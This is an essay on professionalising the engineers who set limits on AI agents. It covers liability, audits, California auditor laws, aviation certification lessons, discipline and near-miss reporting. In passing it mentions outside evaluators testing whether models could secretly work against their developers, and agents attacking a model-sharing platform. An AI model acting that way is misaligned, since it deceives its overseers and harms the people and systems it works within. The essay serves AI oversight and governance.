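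Suppose the payment company adds an optional account field and a stranger receives $180. No employee approved the payment, because it was under the limit. The harness builder should answer for passing the new field to the agent without a check. The tester should answer for skipping the field if the agreed tests included it. If the shop had refused to pay for a retest, the shop should answer for that, and its owner shouldn't be able to use the tester's name on last month's report as a defence.

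The table will never cover everything. Two vendors may each disclaim responsibility for the connection between their products, as G.C.E. and Havens effectively did. The deploying company should therefore be responsible for anything that no other party has accepted in writing, because it chose the vendors, it can switch the agent off, and a customer or a family on the humanitarian agency's list can at least find out its name.

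### When one signature is enough

A single signature is useful when the signer controls the work, has enough time and information to judge it, and can stop the launch by refusing. The shop's engineer could reasonably sign a statement that a particular version of the harness enforces a limit of $200 per customer per day, because she wrote the specification and saw all the test results. If the shop's release software won't install a new version without her approval, a manager can't quietly bypass her. The shop may still want to let the owner override her, but the software should record the override under the owner's name.

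Missouri's rule on disclaimers would be useful here. The engineer could sign the specification and the test report, name the model version she tested and disclaim responsibility for any other. Otherwise, signing for "the agent" could make her answerable for changes the developer later makes to the model.

Someone who lacks even one of those powers becomes a scapegoat by signing. If a tester reports that the agent overpays and the manager launches it anyway, the tester's signature on the launch form shows only that she was present. The same goes for the signature of an engineer who is given 200 pages to review on the afternoon of the launch.

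The employee who approves refunds is in the weakest position. Suppose 5% of the shop's 50,000 monthly refunds are over the limit. At five minutes each, those 2,500 approvals would take about 208 hours, which is more than a full-time job. An employee with an hour a day for the task would have about 32 seconds per request. A fraudulent refund will eventually get through with the employee's name on it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

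### Named people in European and English rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk.

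The most useful requirement in Article 26 is that the person overseeing an agent has authority. A benefits office that gave a caseworker 32 seconds per decision and no right to overrule the agent would probably break the rule, even if she had a certificate. The Act creates a need for qualified people, but it doesn't establish a profession or say which qualification counts as competence, and its fines fall mainly on organisations.

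These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as public benefits and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

England's rules for health software specify who must do the safety work. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that put the software into use. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a clinician with current professional registration and training in risk management. The officer oversees a log of ways the software could harm patients and approves the safety case, a documented argument that the software is safe enough to use. Senior managers authorise the launch and accept the remaining risk.

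A hospital and its supplier each have a named officer, so the two can ask each other what they have assumed. Nobody did this between G.C.E. and Havens. Dividing responsibility between the officer and senior management is also sensible, because the person who assesses the evidence doesn't have to answer for a business decision. One weakness is that a doctor may know exactly how a wrong dose would hurt a patient but be unable to tell whether the code prevents it. An agent that recommends doses would need a constraint engineer as well as the clinician.

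### Negligence and malpractice

If the shop hires a freelancer and loses money, a court may have to decide whether her work was careless. In an ordinary negligence case, the court asks what a reasonable person would have done, and it may find that a whole trade has been careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after they missed weather warnings for lack of working radios. Few tugs at the time carried reliable radios for receiving such warnings, but the court still held the owner responsible.

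Under a professional standard of care, the court compares the defendant with competent members of her profession. Suppose a freelance constraint engineer tested only single refunds, as most engineers in her field do. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury could decide that she should also have tested four small refunds because doing so was easy and obvious. Under the professional standard, she would have a good defence if other engineers testified that competent colleagues also left out that test.

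Sharma expects a professional standard to protect careful engineers. An engineer could cite the profession's written standards when refusing an order, and could point to them in court if she had followed them. This protection depends on the quality of the standards. Constraint engineers have few settled customs, and a court might find that the customary practice in 2026 is to copy the vendor's example.

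Choi doubts that AI modellers' customs deserve deference, so he would apply strict liability to their work for now, though he is readier to treat software developers as professionals. A wrong refund could be hard to assign to either group, because the model proposed it and ordinary code allowed it. Under strict liability, the company would pay whether the fault lay in the model or the code, which would give the engineer some protection even without a profession.

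In practice, employees face less risk from lawsuits than freelancers, because employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence and have more money to pay damages. People with purely financial losses may not be able to sue for negligence, since many American courts limit such claims between strangers. This might prevent a family that lost its aid from suing.

The Hyatt case also limits an engineer's ability to use custom as a defence. Duncan and Gillum argued that engineers customarily let fabricators design such connections. The court held that custom can't override a statute, so evidence of it was irrelevant to whether they should be disciplined. Although the case was disciplinary, people suing designers in Missouri have cited it to argue that a seal creates a duty beyond the ordinary professional standard, according to *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*. If courts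 accepted that argument, sealing a design would increase an engineer's legal risk however carefully she worked.

Missouri's board had to prove gross negligence rather than an ordinary mistake. The state's commission defined gross negligence as conscious indifference to a professional duty. The appeal court added that engineers owe more care when their designs could do more harm. A constraint engineer who never thought of split refunds has probably made an ordinary mistake. One who dismissed a colleague's question about them, as Duncan dismissed the technician's, would be closer to indifference, particularly if the agent decided who receives food.

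### Insurance

G.C.E.'s total fee for the Hyatt was $247,500. Victims and their families received about $140 million in judgments and settlements from the companies involved, more than 500 times that fee. Few engineers could accept responsibility on that scale without insurance.

Professional liability insurance pays for legal defence and for losses that negligent work causes, up to a limit. A freelancer who charges $5,000 to set up a refund agent might face a 1 in 200 chance of a $100,000 claim. The expected loss is $500, so an insurer could cover it for a tolerable share of her fee. If an intake agent carried the same chance of a $5 million claim, the expected loss would be $25,000, five times her fee. She would have to charge far more, limit her liability by contract or turn down the work.

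Insurers also have very little history to estimate those chances from. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general business policies. A freelancer should therefore check that her policy covers agents before signing anything. An employee should ask whether her employer's policy covers her personally, and whether it will still do so after she leaves, because many policies cover only claims made while they are in force.

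Insurance doesn't replace a licence or a certificate. It covers negligence but normally excludes deliberate wrongdoing, and it can't restore an engineer's reputation. It may even weaken her position if the firm's owner decides that an insured mistake is cheaper than a late launch. An insurer could prevent that by requiring her approval before each release and refusing to pay when the firm has overridden her decision.

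### Refusing and reporting

An engineer who refuses to sign may lose her job. In most American states, employers can dismiss people for almost any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. Under professional codes, engineers should still object. Under NSPE's code, an engineer should notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority when someone overrules her judgement in a way that endangers life or property.

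Courts have sometimes protected professionals who refuse, but within narrow limits. Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho, objected in 1975 to developing a medicine for children and elderly people because it contained a lot of saccharin. She resigned after the company took her off the project, and then sued. In 1980 New Jersey's highest court ruled that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a clear public policy, and that a professional code can sometimes express such a policy. Pierce still lost, because the court found that the Hippocratic oath didn't clearly forbid the research, which had not yet reached patients.

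The ruling is a problem for any profession that relies on a general promise to do no harm. A specific rule, such as "do not approve an agent that can change its own limits", would protect a constraint engineer better. Her manager would know in advance what she had to refuse, and a court could see whether the manager had ordered her to break the rule.

Laws on reporting are more developed. Since January 2026, California has protected certain employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The law covers people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, so it could protect a constraint engineer at one of those companies. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The engineers at the shop and the humanitarian agency wouldn't qualify.

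The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Until the Act's high-risk duties apply, though, someone who reports that a benefits office has given its caseworkers no authority to stop an agent may not be reporting a breach.

Most constraint engineers will therefore have to depend on their contracts for protection for now. A contract could state that the engineer may withhold approval in writing, that the company won't punish her for doing so in good faith, and that a named director must sign any decision to launch without it. The company could still dismiss her on another pretext, but it could no longer launch the agent under her name.

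## Checking the engineers' work from outside and disciplining failures

A contract that lets an engineer withhold her approval protects other people only if her judgement is good. She may approve a limit that doesn't work, and she would have trouble noticing, because she tends to test for the problems she thought of while writing it. The shop's owner could hire a freelancer to spend two days trying to get more than $200 out of the agent, and ask for a report that the engineer can't edit.

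The freelancer would be acting as an auditor. Auditors need many of the same skills as constraint engineers, but they must not help build the constraints they audit. If the freelancer repairs the limit, she becomes one of its engineers, and somebody else should check it next time.

### Why lawmakers started with auditors

California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. It has not regulated the engineers whose work the auditors will check.

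The order follows from an earlier Californian law, SB 53, which covers the developers of the most advanced models. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law leaves those companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. This approach requires competent and independent people to do the checking.

Auditors are also easier to define than constraint engineers, because a legislature can define an audit by its purpose without listing the acts that count as engineering. Most auditors sell their services to other companies, so an industrial exemption would excuse few of them. In accounting, American states make a similar distinction by requiring a licence to audit a company's accounts but not to keep its books.

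### California's compulsory register

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, AB 1405, requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 to be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The freelancer at the shop probably wouldn't have to register, because no state law sets the refund limit.

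The independence rules are stricter than the entry requirements. A registered auditor may not evaluate a system that it materially designed, built or operated for the client. It also may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. People conducting an audit may not look for a job with the client until the audit is over. An earlier draft would also have barred them from joining the client for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped that rule, so they can apply as soon as the audit ends.

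Each report must list the deficiencies found, suggest remedies where appropriate, and describe what the auditor couldn't assess. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. This long retention period is useful because a family that lost its aid might take years to learn that an agent made the decision.

AB 1405 does not require auditors to pass an examination. An audit team's members must "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, and the auditor must sign a statement that the audit followed the law. But an "AI auditor" can be a corporation, so the signature doesn't necessarily expose any individual engineer to discipline.

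Accountants are the exception. They and their firms can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate and can revoke the accountant's licence. The state could hold accountants individually responsible because they already had a profession, whereas a software specialist on the same audit may have no licence. Having an established profession also gives accounting firms a head start in competing for this work.

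### The voluntary tier

The second law, SB 813, creates a higher status for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. The state will designate them as independent verification organisations. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), they may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but no payment may depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and consider grounds such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

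SB 813 doesn't require AI developers or users to undergo an audit, and the incentive to get one is mainly legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's summary calls the meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the company. If an auditor had told the shop about split refunds and the owner had done nothing, the report would be strong evidence against her. This gives careless companies a reason not to commission an audit.

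Other California laws do require some audits. SB 1119 requires companies that run companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

On 18 September, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directs the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to open the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029 because the statute sets that date.

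The order also called for recommendations on stronger laws. The state released the recommendations on 18 November. They would replace the voluntary approach with state baseline standards and compulsory independent testing throughout a model's development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports. Developers would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents instead of 15 days.

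None of this is binding until the legislature acts. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Illinois and the White House accord

Unlike California, Illinois, through its SB 315, requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

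The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but can't be enforced in court. The White House announced deadlines after a meeting on 3 December. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet that quotes the White House statement, says the companies will each hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to publish a timetable for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Building those controls is constraint engineering, but the reported commitments don't include any qualification for the people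 who will do it.

| Measure | Is an audit compulsory? | What it asks of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register to do covered audits | Auditors must avoid certain jobs and conflicts of interest |
| California's SB 813 | No | No personal credential; organisations must engage experts |
| California's November recommendations | Yes, if the legislature adopts them | The proposed licence is for organisations |
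| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, for large developers each year from 2028 | The duty to have an audit falls on the developer |
| White House accord | Companies have promised one | No reported duties |

The shop and the humanitarian agency could comply with every measure in the table without anyone checking their agents. The compulsory and promised audits are for large developers, apart from California's proposals, which would set baseline standards for all AI companies. A smaller organisation's agent would get an audit only if a customer, donor or insurer asked for one.

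### Engineers who approve aircraft for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf. They are supposed to judge the design as the FAA would, although the manufacturer pays them. From 2009, Boeing chose these employees itself, under an authorisation that covered the whole company. By the time of the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw their work.

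Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, and in both crashes the sensor it was using gave false readings. The software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

After an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020. It found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and that Boeing kept the design. Of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA and answered a 2016 company survey, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found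 cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the FAA's own specialists, so the pressure would have remained even if the FAA had employed the checkers directly.

The survey doesn't show that pressure caused the MCAS mistake, and people who felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. But these were experienced engineers with legal authority to withhold approval, which no constraint engineer has today. That authority was not enough when their pay and promotion depended on the company whose designs they were judging.

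Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new employee whom a maker of large airliners chooses for this role, and must assign each one an adviser at the agency. The employees may talk to the FAA directly. The law now applies to supervisors as well as firms, and a supervisor who interferes with the employees' work can be fined personally. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems, such as MCAS, that can move the controls without a pilot's command.

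The Act required an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised the unit, which reduced opportunities for interference, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators examine their work. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Depending on the work, evaluators may see source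 code, training data and unfinished models, and talk to the engineers responsible.

Goodfire, the fourth, will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This may well be the most useful of the four projects, but it partly involves helping to build the models. Under a rule like the one in AB 1405, Goodfire couldn't later audit anything it had materially helped to develop.

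These evaluators have a big advantage over Boeing's employees because OpenAI doesn't set their salaries. But OpenAI did choose them, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and relied on a model from the same family as the attackers. These facts don't show that METR held anything back, but an outsider can't tell from the report whether it did.

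Several proposals would weaken the tie between the company and its evaluator. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Under California's recommendations, the state would consider assigning evaluations to auditors so that companies couldn't pick a lenient one. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the recommendations would also have verification organisations give regulators their unredacted findings. Boeing's employees gained a comparable right to speak to the FAA only after the crashes.

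The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators in the leading AI companies. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI governance lab at the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, objects that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." The FAA, by comparison, can ground an aircraft or refuse to certify it. California wants the power to order an emergency shutdown, but UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. If an evaluator found a serious fault that met neither condition, the company could leave it unfixed unless the law also required a fix.

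### From complaint to sanction

An audit can show that a limit failed without showing that its engineer did anything wrong. Deciding whether the engineer was at fault is a job for a disciplinary body. Suppose the humanitarian agency's intake agent wrongly removes 50 families from the list of beneficiaries, and a caseworker complains about the certified engineer who approved the agent.

Anyone should be able to complain, including colleagues and the families. The body should also open cases without a complaint, because the families may not know that an engineer was involved. Staff would first dismiss complaints unrelated to the engineer's work, such as disagreements over who deserves aid.

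An investigator who understands agents would compare the specification, the test reports and the agent's records with the standard in force when the engineer gave approval. This is difficult for a voluntary certifying body, which can't compel an employer to hand over records, and easier for a state agency with legal powers. A certifying body could refuse to certify engineers unless their employers agreed in advance to cooperate with investigations, but many employers would probably decline.

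The people who investigate shouldn't decide the case. A panel of engineers and lay members should hear both sides, and the engineer should see the evidence and be able to call witnesses. If she can show that she asked for two weeks of testing and a manager allowed two days, the panel should take that into account, but it can't discipline the manager unless he holds a certificate too.

The sanction should depend more on what the engineer did than on how much harm followed, because two engineers can make the same mistake and, by bad luck, only one of them causes harm.

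| Finding | A reasonable sanction |
|---|---|
| She followed the standard and the limit failed anyway | None, and a review of the standard |
| She forgot one required test | Training, or a second engineer's review of her approvals for a year |
| She repeatedly approved agents without testing them | Suspension until she passes the practical examination again |
| She hid failed test runs or invented results | Removal |

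The full disciplinary process can take too long in serious cases. The Missouri appeal court upheld the revocation of the Hyatt engineers' licences seven years after the walkways fell. A disciplinary body should be able to suspend an engineer temporarily when there is strong evidence that her work is still dangerous, as long as it gives her an early hearing.

Sanctions should be published, because a sanction that nobody knows about doesn't protect the next client. In June 2012, part of a shopping mall's roof collapsed in Elliot Lake, Ontario, killing two people. Weeks earlier, an engineer who had already lost his licence over other work had inspected the building and reported that it was structurally sound. The public inquiry recommended that Ontario's engineering regulator put disciplinary information about its members on its website. An online register of constraint engineers should show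 current sanctions and past serious findings. Dismissed complaints should stay private, because otherwise a competitor could damage an engineer's reputation just by making one.

### When boards punish too few people

Critics of professional boards complain more often about leniency than harshness. The best-known figures come from *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* (2011), an analysis of a national database by the consumer group Public Citizen. Over about two decades, hospitals had revoked or restricted the privileges of 10,672 doctors, and state boards had taken no action against 5,887 (55%) of them.

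Some of those hospital decisions may have been about office politics or minor infractions, but the doctors' own colleagues had still found a problem and recorded it. Constraint engineers' mistakes would usually leave much less of a record. A company that finds a bad limit can fix it overnight and let the engineer go with a good reference, without a complaint ever reaching the board.

The board can't rely on complaints alone, so it could also inspect a random sample of finished work. If it has 1,000 certified engineers and reviews one file from each of 50 of them a year, and 5% of the files have serious faults, it has about a 92% chance of finding at least one faulty file (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). It would miss most of the other faulty files, but every engineer would have about a 40% chance of being inspected at least once in ten years, which might be enough to make her keep her test reports in order.

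American law already has a precedent for inspecting auditors in this way. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board can fine individual accountants or bar them from such work. Compulsory fees on the audited companies provide most of its funding, so a company can't punish a tough inspector by hiring someone else. A regulator of AI auditors could use the same arrangement.

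### Why reports of near misses must be separate

More punishment also discourages people from admitting mistakes. Suppose the shop's engineer discovers that the refund tool has accepted any destination account for a week, though luckily no one exploited the fault. If she has to report it to the body that can revoke her certificate, she will be tempted to fix it and say nothing, even though a hundred other shops may have the same tool.

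Aviation learned this from a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, took over the reports. Its staff remove identifying details before sharing what they learn. The FAA also agreed not to use the reports against the people who send them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes,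 accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot can't rely on it if the FAA has found that they committed another violation in the previous five years.

Constraint engineers could copy most of this. A university or non-profit could receive the reports, and the disciplinary body would promise not to ask for them, though it could still investigate the same event using other evidence. An engineer who hid failed tests could therefore still be disciplined after confessing, but one who found a spare account field and warned everyone else would have little to fear.

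California's new reporting channels are reasonable ways to find wrongdoing, but an engineer would be unwise to use them to describe her own mistake. Under AB 1405, the agency will keep misconduct reports for as long as the auditor is registered, plus ten years, and may share them with other agencies for enforcement. Under SB 53, companies report critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can enforce the law against a company that breaks it.

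Keeping reports anonymous will also be harder than it is for pilots. Thousands of flights a day look alike, but if a report mentions a thousand agents attacking a platform for sharing models, most readers will know which company it came from. The scheme would work best for common tools, such as payment connections and approval queues, where hundreds of engineers could have written the same report. Engineers at the largest AI companies might have to share near misses in a closed group under a confidentiality agreement. The shop's engineer would then learn of a fault only after the group had agreed on a version to publish.

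## Building the institutions and measuring whether they work

Constraint engineers have no organisation that could collect near-miss reports or appoint a disciplinary panel. They could build one in steps, starting each step only when the one before has worked.

| Step | What it produces | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner association | Members who can meet, vote and pay dues | Several hundred members, with no more than a tenth from any one employer |
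| Shared incident cases | Anonymous accounts of how limits failed | Engineers who read a case separately mostly agree on its cause |
| Code of ethics | Specific duties, such as when to refuse approval | Members who apply the code to the cases mostly reach the same answers |
| Curriculum | Courses and exercises with planted faults | Students find faults that the course didn't cover |
| Pilot certification | A practical examination for about 100 volunteers | Scores match the quality of candidates' real work |
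| Recognition by buyers and insurers | Contracts and policies that ask for the certificate | Buyers keep asking after subsidies end, and the agents do less harm |
| Law | A legal duty for one class of agents | Regular reviews, with repeal if the benefits don't appear |

The thresholds are open to argument, but there are reasons for the order of the steps. The code of ethics comes last in Wilensky's sequence but early here, because engineers need specific grounds for refusing an instruction. It follows the incident cases because they show which duties would have mattered. Whether engineers can agree on what caused the failures is also a practical test of whether the field has the stable knowledge that the 2013 cybersecurity committee wanted. If they can't agree, an examination would be premature, but the shop's engineer could still learn from the cases.

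An association short of money will be tempted to skip to certification, because it can sell examinations. Employers might then ask for a certificate before anyone knows how well it indicates competence.

The IAPP, the association for privacy and AI governance professionals, is more worried about delay. It argues that future regulations will depend on professional structures already being in place, and that waiting for new laws would "inexcusably delay" protections that people need now. The sequence above also puts most of the institutions before the law. But the IAPP's own history suggests that buyers may not recognise a profession until a law forces them to look for its members.

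### Privacy officers

The IAPP was founded in 2000. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. It requires public authorities, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge of data protection law and practice. According to the IAPP, Germany was the only European country with a similar requirement before the GDPR.

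The IAPP first forecast a need for at least 28,000 data protection officers, and later raised this to as many as 75,000 posts worldwide. After the GDPR's first year, Fennessy (2019) estimated in *Study* that 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered an officer.

That number overstates the law's effect. Nearly 200,000 of the organisations were in Germany, which already required officers. Organisations can also share an officer, and in France almost 52,000 organisations had just under 18,000 officers. If the French ratio held in the other countries, the 300,000 organisations outside Germany would have had about 100,000 officers, which is still more than the forecast for the whole world.

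The IAPP grew at the same time. IAPP (2018) reported that membership had risen by 47% in a year, to more than 44,000. Its revenue rose from $19.6 million in 2016 to $42.5 million in 2018 and $71.3 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*. The IAPP now claims more than 90,000 members and 100,000 certifications awarded, though one person can hold several.

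The GDPR doesn't require data protection officers to hold a certificate, but it created demand for people who could show expertise, and an association that already had an examination was well placed to meet it. The IAPP has a financial interest in its argument for professionalising AI governance. In 2022 it earned $18.9 million of its $58.3 million revenue from training and certification, according to the tax filing that ProPublica published. Its AI governance examination cost $649 for members and $799 for others when it launched in 2024, as Global Security Mag's *IAPP Launches New AI Governance Professional Certification* reported.

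There is less evidence that the officers helped. IAPP's *Only nine percent of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR* found that nearly three in four organisations subject to the law had an officer. Low reported compliance doesn't prove that officers are useless, because an expert may notice breaches an amateur would miss. But the survey had no comparable group of organisations without officers, so it can't show that officers helped either.

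The law also makes the officer independent of the organisation that pays her. Yet in the 2018 survey, almost six in ten people who oversaw their organisations' privacy decisions had also taken on the officer's duties, so many of them were presumably checking their own decisions.

A law on agents could require organisations to appoint a responsible person, as the GDPR does, without requiring that person to hold a licence. The EU's AI Act will take a similar approach to the people who oversee high-risk systems. A certificate would be one way to show competence. To avoid the problem in the survey, the law should bar the manager who wants the agent launched from appointing himself.

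### The UK Cyber Security Council

Britain tried to build a profession in cybersecurity without generally requiring employers by law to hire its members. The UK Cyber Security Council grew out of a 2016 government strategy and received its royal charter in 2022. It awards four titles, from Associate to Chartered. Warwick CIM's *Professionalisation and Inclusion* describes a framework of 15 specialisms, in which the Council licenses other organisations to assess candidates.

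Just over 100 people joined the UK Cyber Security Council's register after the first pilots, according to National Technology News' *Cyber Security Council welcomes first cohort of chartered professionals*. The Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) records another 386 approvals that year, 67% more than the year before. The Council's chief executive wrote in teiss' *The Associate Cyber Security Professional registration* that the register had passed 1,000 by spring 2026.

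About 143,000 people worked in British cybersecurity in 2024, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025). The register covers only roughly one in 140 of them, but the titles are just a few years old.

According to the trustees' report, growth was slower than forecast partly because few people joined except through pilots, by becoming assessors or through government-funded schemes. The government and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped 306 people pay for registration that year. The licensed organisations also had too few assessors, and there were concerns about the quality of the assessors and their assessments. A board for constraint engineers would probably also be short of assessors.

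The UK Cyber Security Council also depends heavily on public money. About £1.1 million of its £1.5 million income came from DSIT, whose grant will shrink over three years. The auditors warned that the Council might have trouble surviving if commercial income didn't grow as forecast. ISC2, one of the organisations the Council licenses, had revenue of $86.1 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *International Information System Security Certification Consortium*. The Council might hesitate to withdraw a licence from an assessor that size, particularly while assessors are scarce.

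Government buyers have increased demand for the Council's titles more than the charter did. The NCSC's CHECK scheme approves companies to test the security of government systems. In November 2024, the NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) replaced approved examinations with the Council's titles. Team leaders needed a title by March 2025 and team members by March 2026, according to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*. Government also uses the titles for its own staff, and the Department for Business and Trade's *A new cyber profession for government* (2026) describes matching the department's jobs to them.

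The Council would like every cybersecurity professional to have to register. In January 2026, The Cyber Scheme (2026) asked Parliament to refer to the titles in a bill on cybersecurity. The Cyber Scheme is one of the organisations licensed to assess candidates for the titles, so it would gain customers if Parliament agreed. The government could get better evidence by comparing the quality of CHECK tests before and after the change, though the difference may be small because the old examinations already set a standard.

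### The plan for an AI assurance profession

The British government wants a profession of people who check AI systems. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, considered three ways to assure the quality of their work. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the government thought the market was too young for it to certify assurance companies, so it decided to start with the practitioners.

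In June 2026 a minister announced a consortium to do this. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. The other members include the national accreditation service, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. No AI developer is among the founding members, but techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes how companies take part through an advisory group led by techUK, a trade association.

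In its first year the consortium is supposed to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering practitioners. It will also set out what information assessors need from the companies they assess, recommend data standards and advise on the route to a recognised profession. A year after the roadmap, techUK's *One year on* reported that the code, the skills framework and the work on access to information were still under way, so Britain does not yet have an AI assurance profession.

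The government also wants the AI assurance industry to grow. BCS cites estimates that the industry employed about 12,500 people and was worth £1.01 billion in 2024, and could be worth £18.8 billion by 2035. A consortium that wants this growth may prefer a register that is easy to join. Recording how many applicants it rejects, and why, would help show whether it favours easy entry.

Constraint engineers could use much of the skills framework and perhaps share the register, with separate entries for builders and assessors. The shop's owner would then know that a registered assessor might never have built an approval queue.

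### Where to put the new body

The engineers could start their own association or join an existing one.

| Host | Independence | Technical depth | Funding | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Computer Society | Broad membership | Strong in software engineering, and publishes SWEBOK | Mainly dues, conferences and publications | International |
| ACM | Broad membership | Strong in computing research | Mainly dues, conferences and publications | International |
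| ISACA | Broad membership, but profits from more candidates | Stronger in audit and management than in building software | Examinations, training and dues | International, and known to employers |
| UK engineering bodies | Royal charters and existing disciplinary rules | Strong in safety-critical engineering | Dues and registration fees | Mostly Britain |
| New association | Vulnerable while it has few members | Closest to the work | None at first | Small |

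The IEEE Computer Society looks like the best first host. A group within it could collect incident cases and extend SWEBOK, and would have other income until certification was ready. The society's main weakness is that it moves slowly. SWEBOK was slow to cover DevOps, for example, so the group would need permission to publish its own dated lists between SWEBOK editions.

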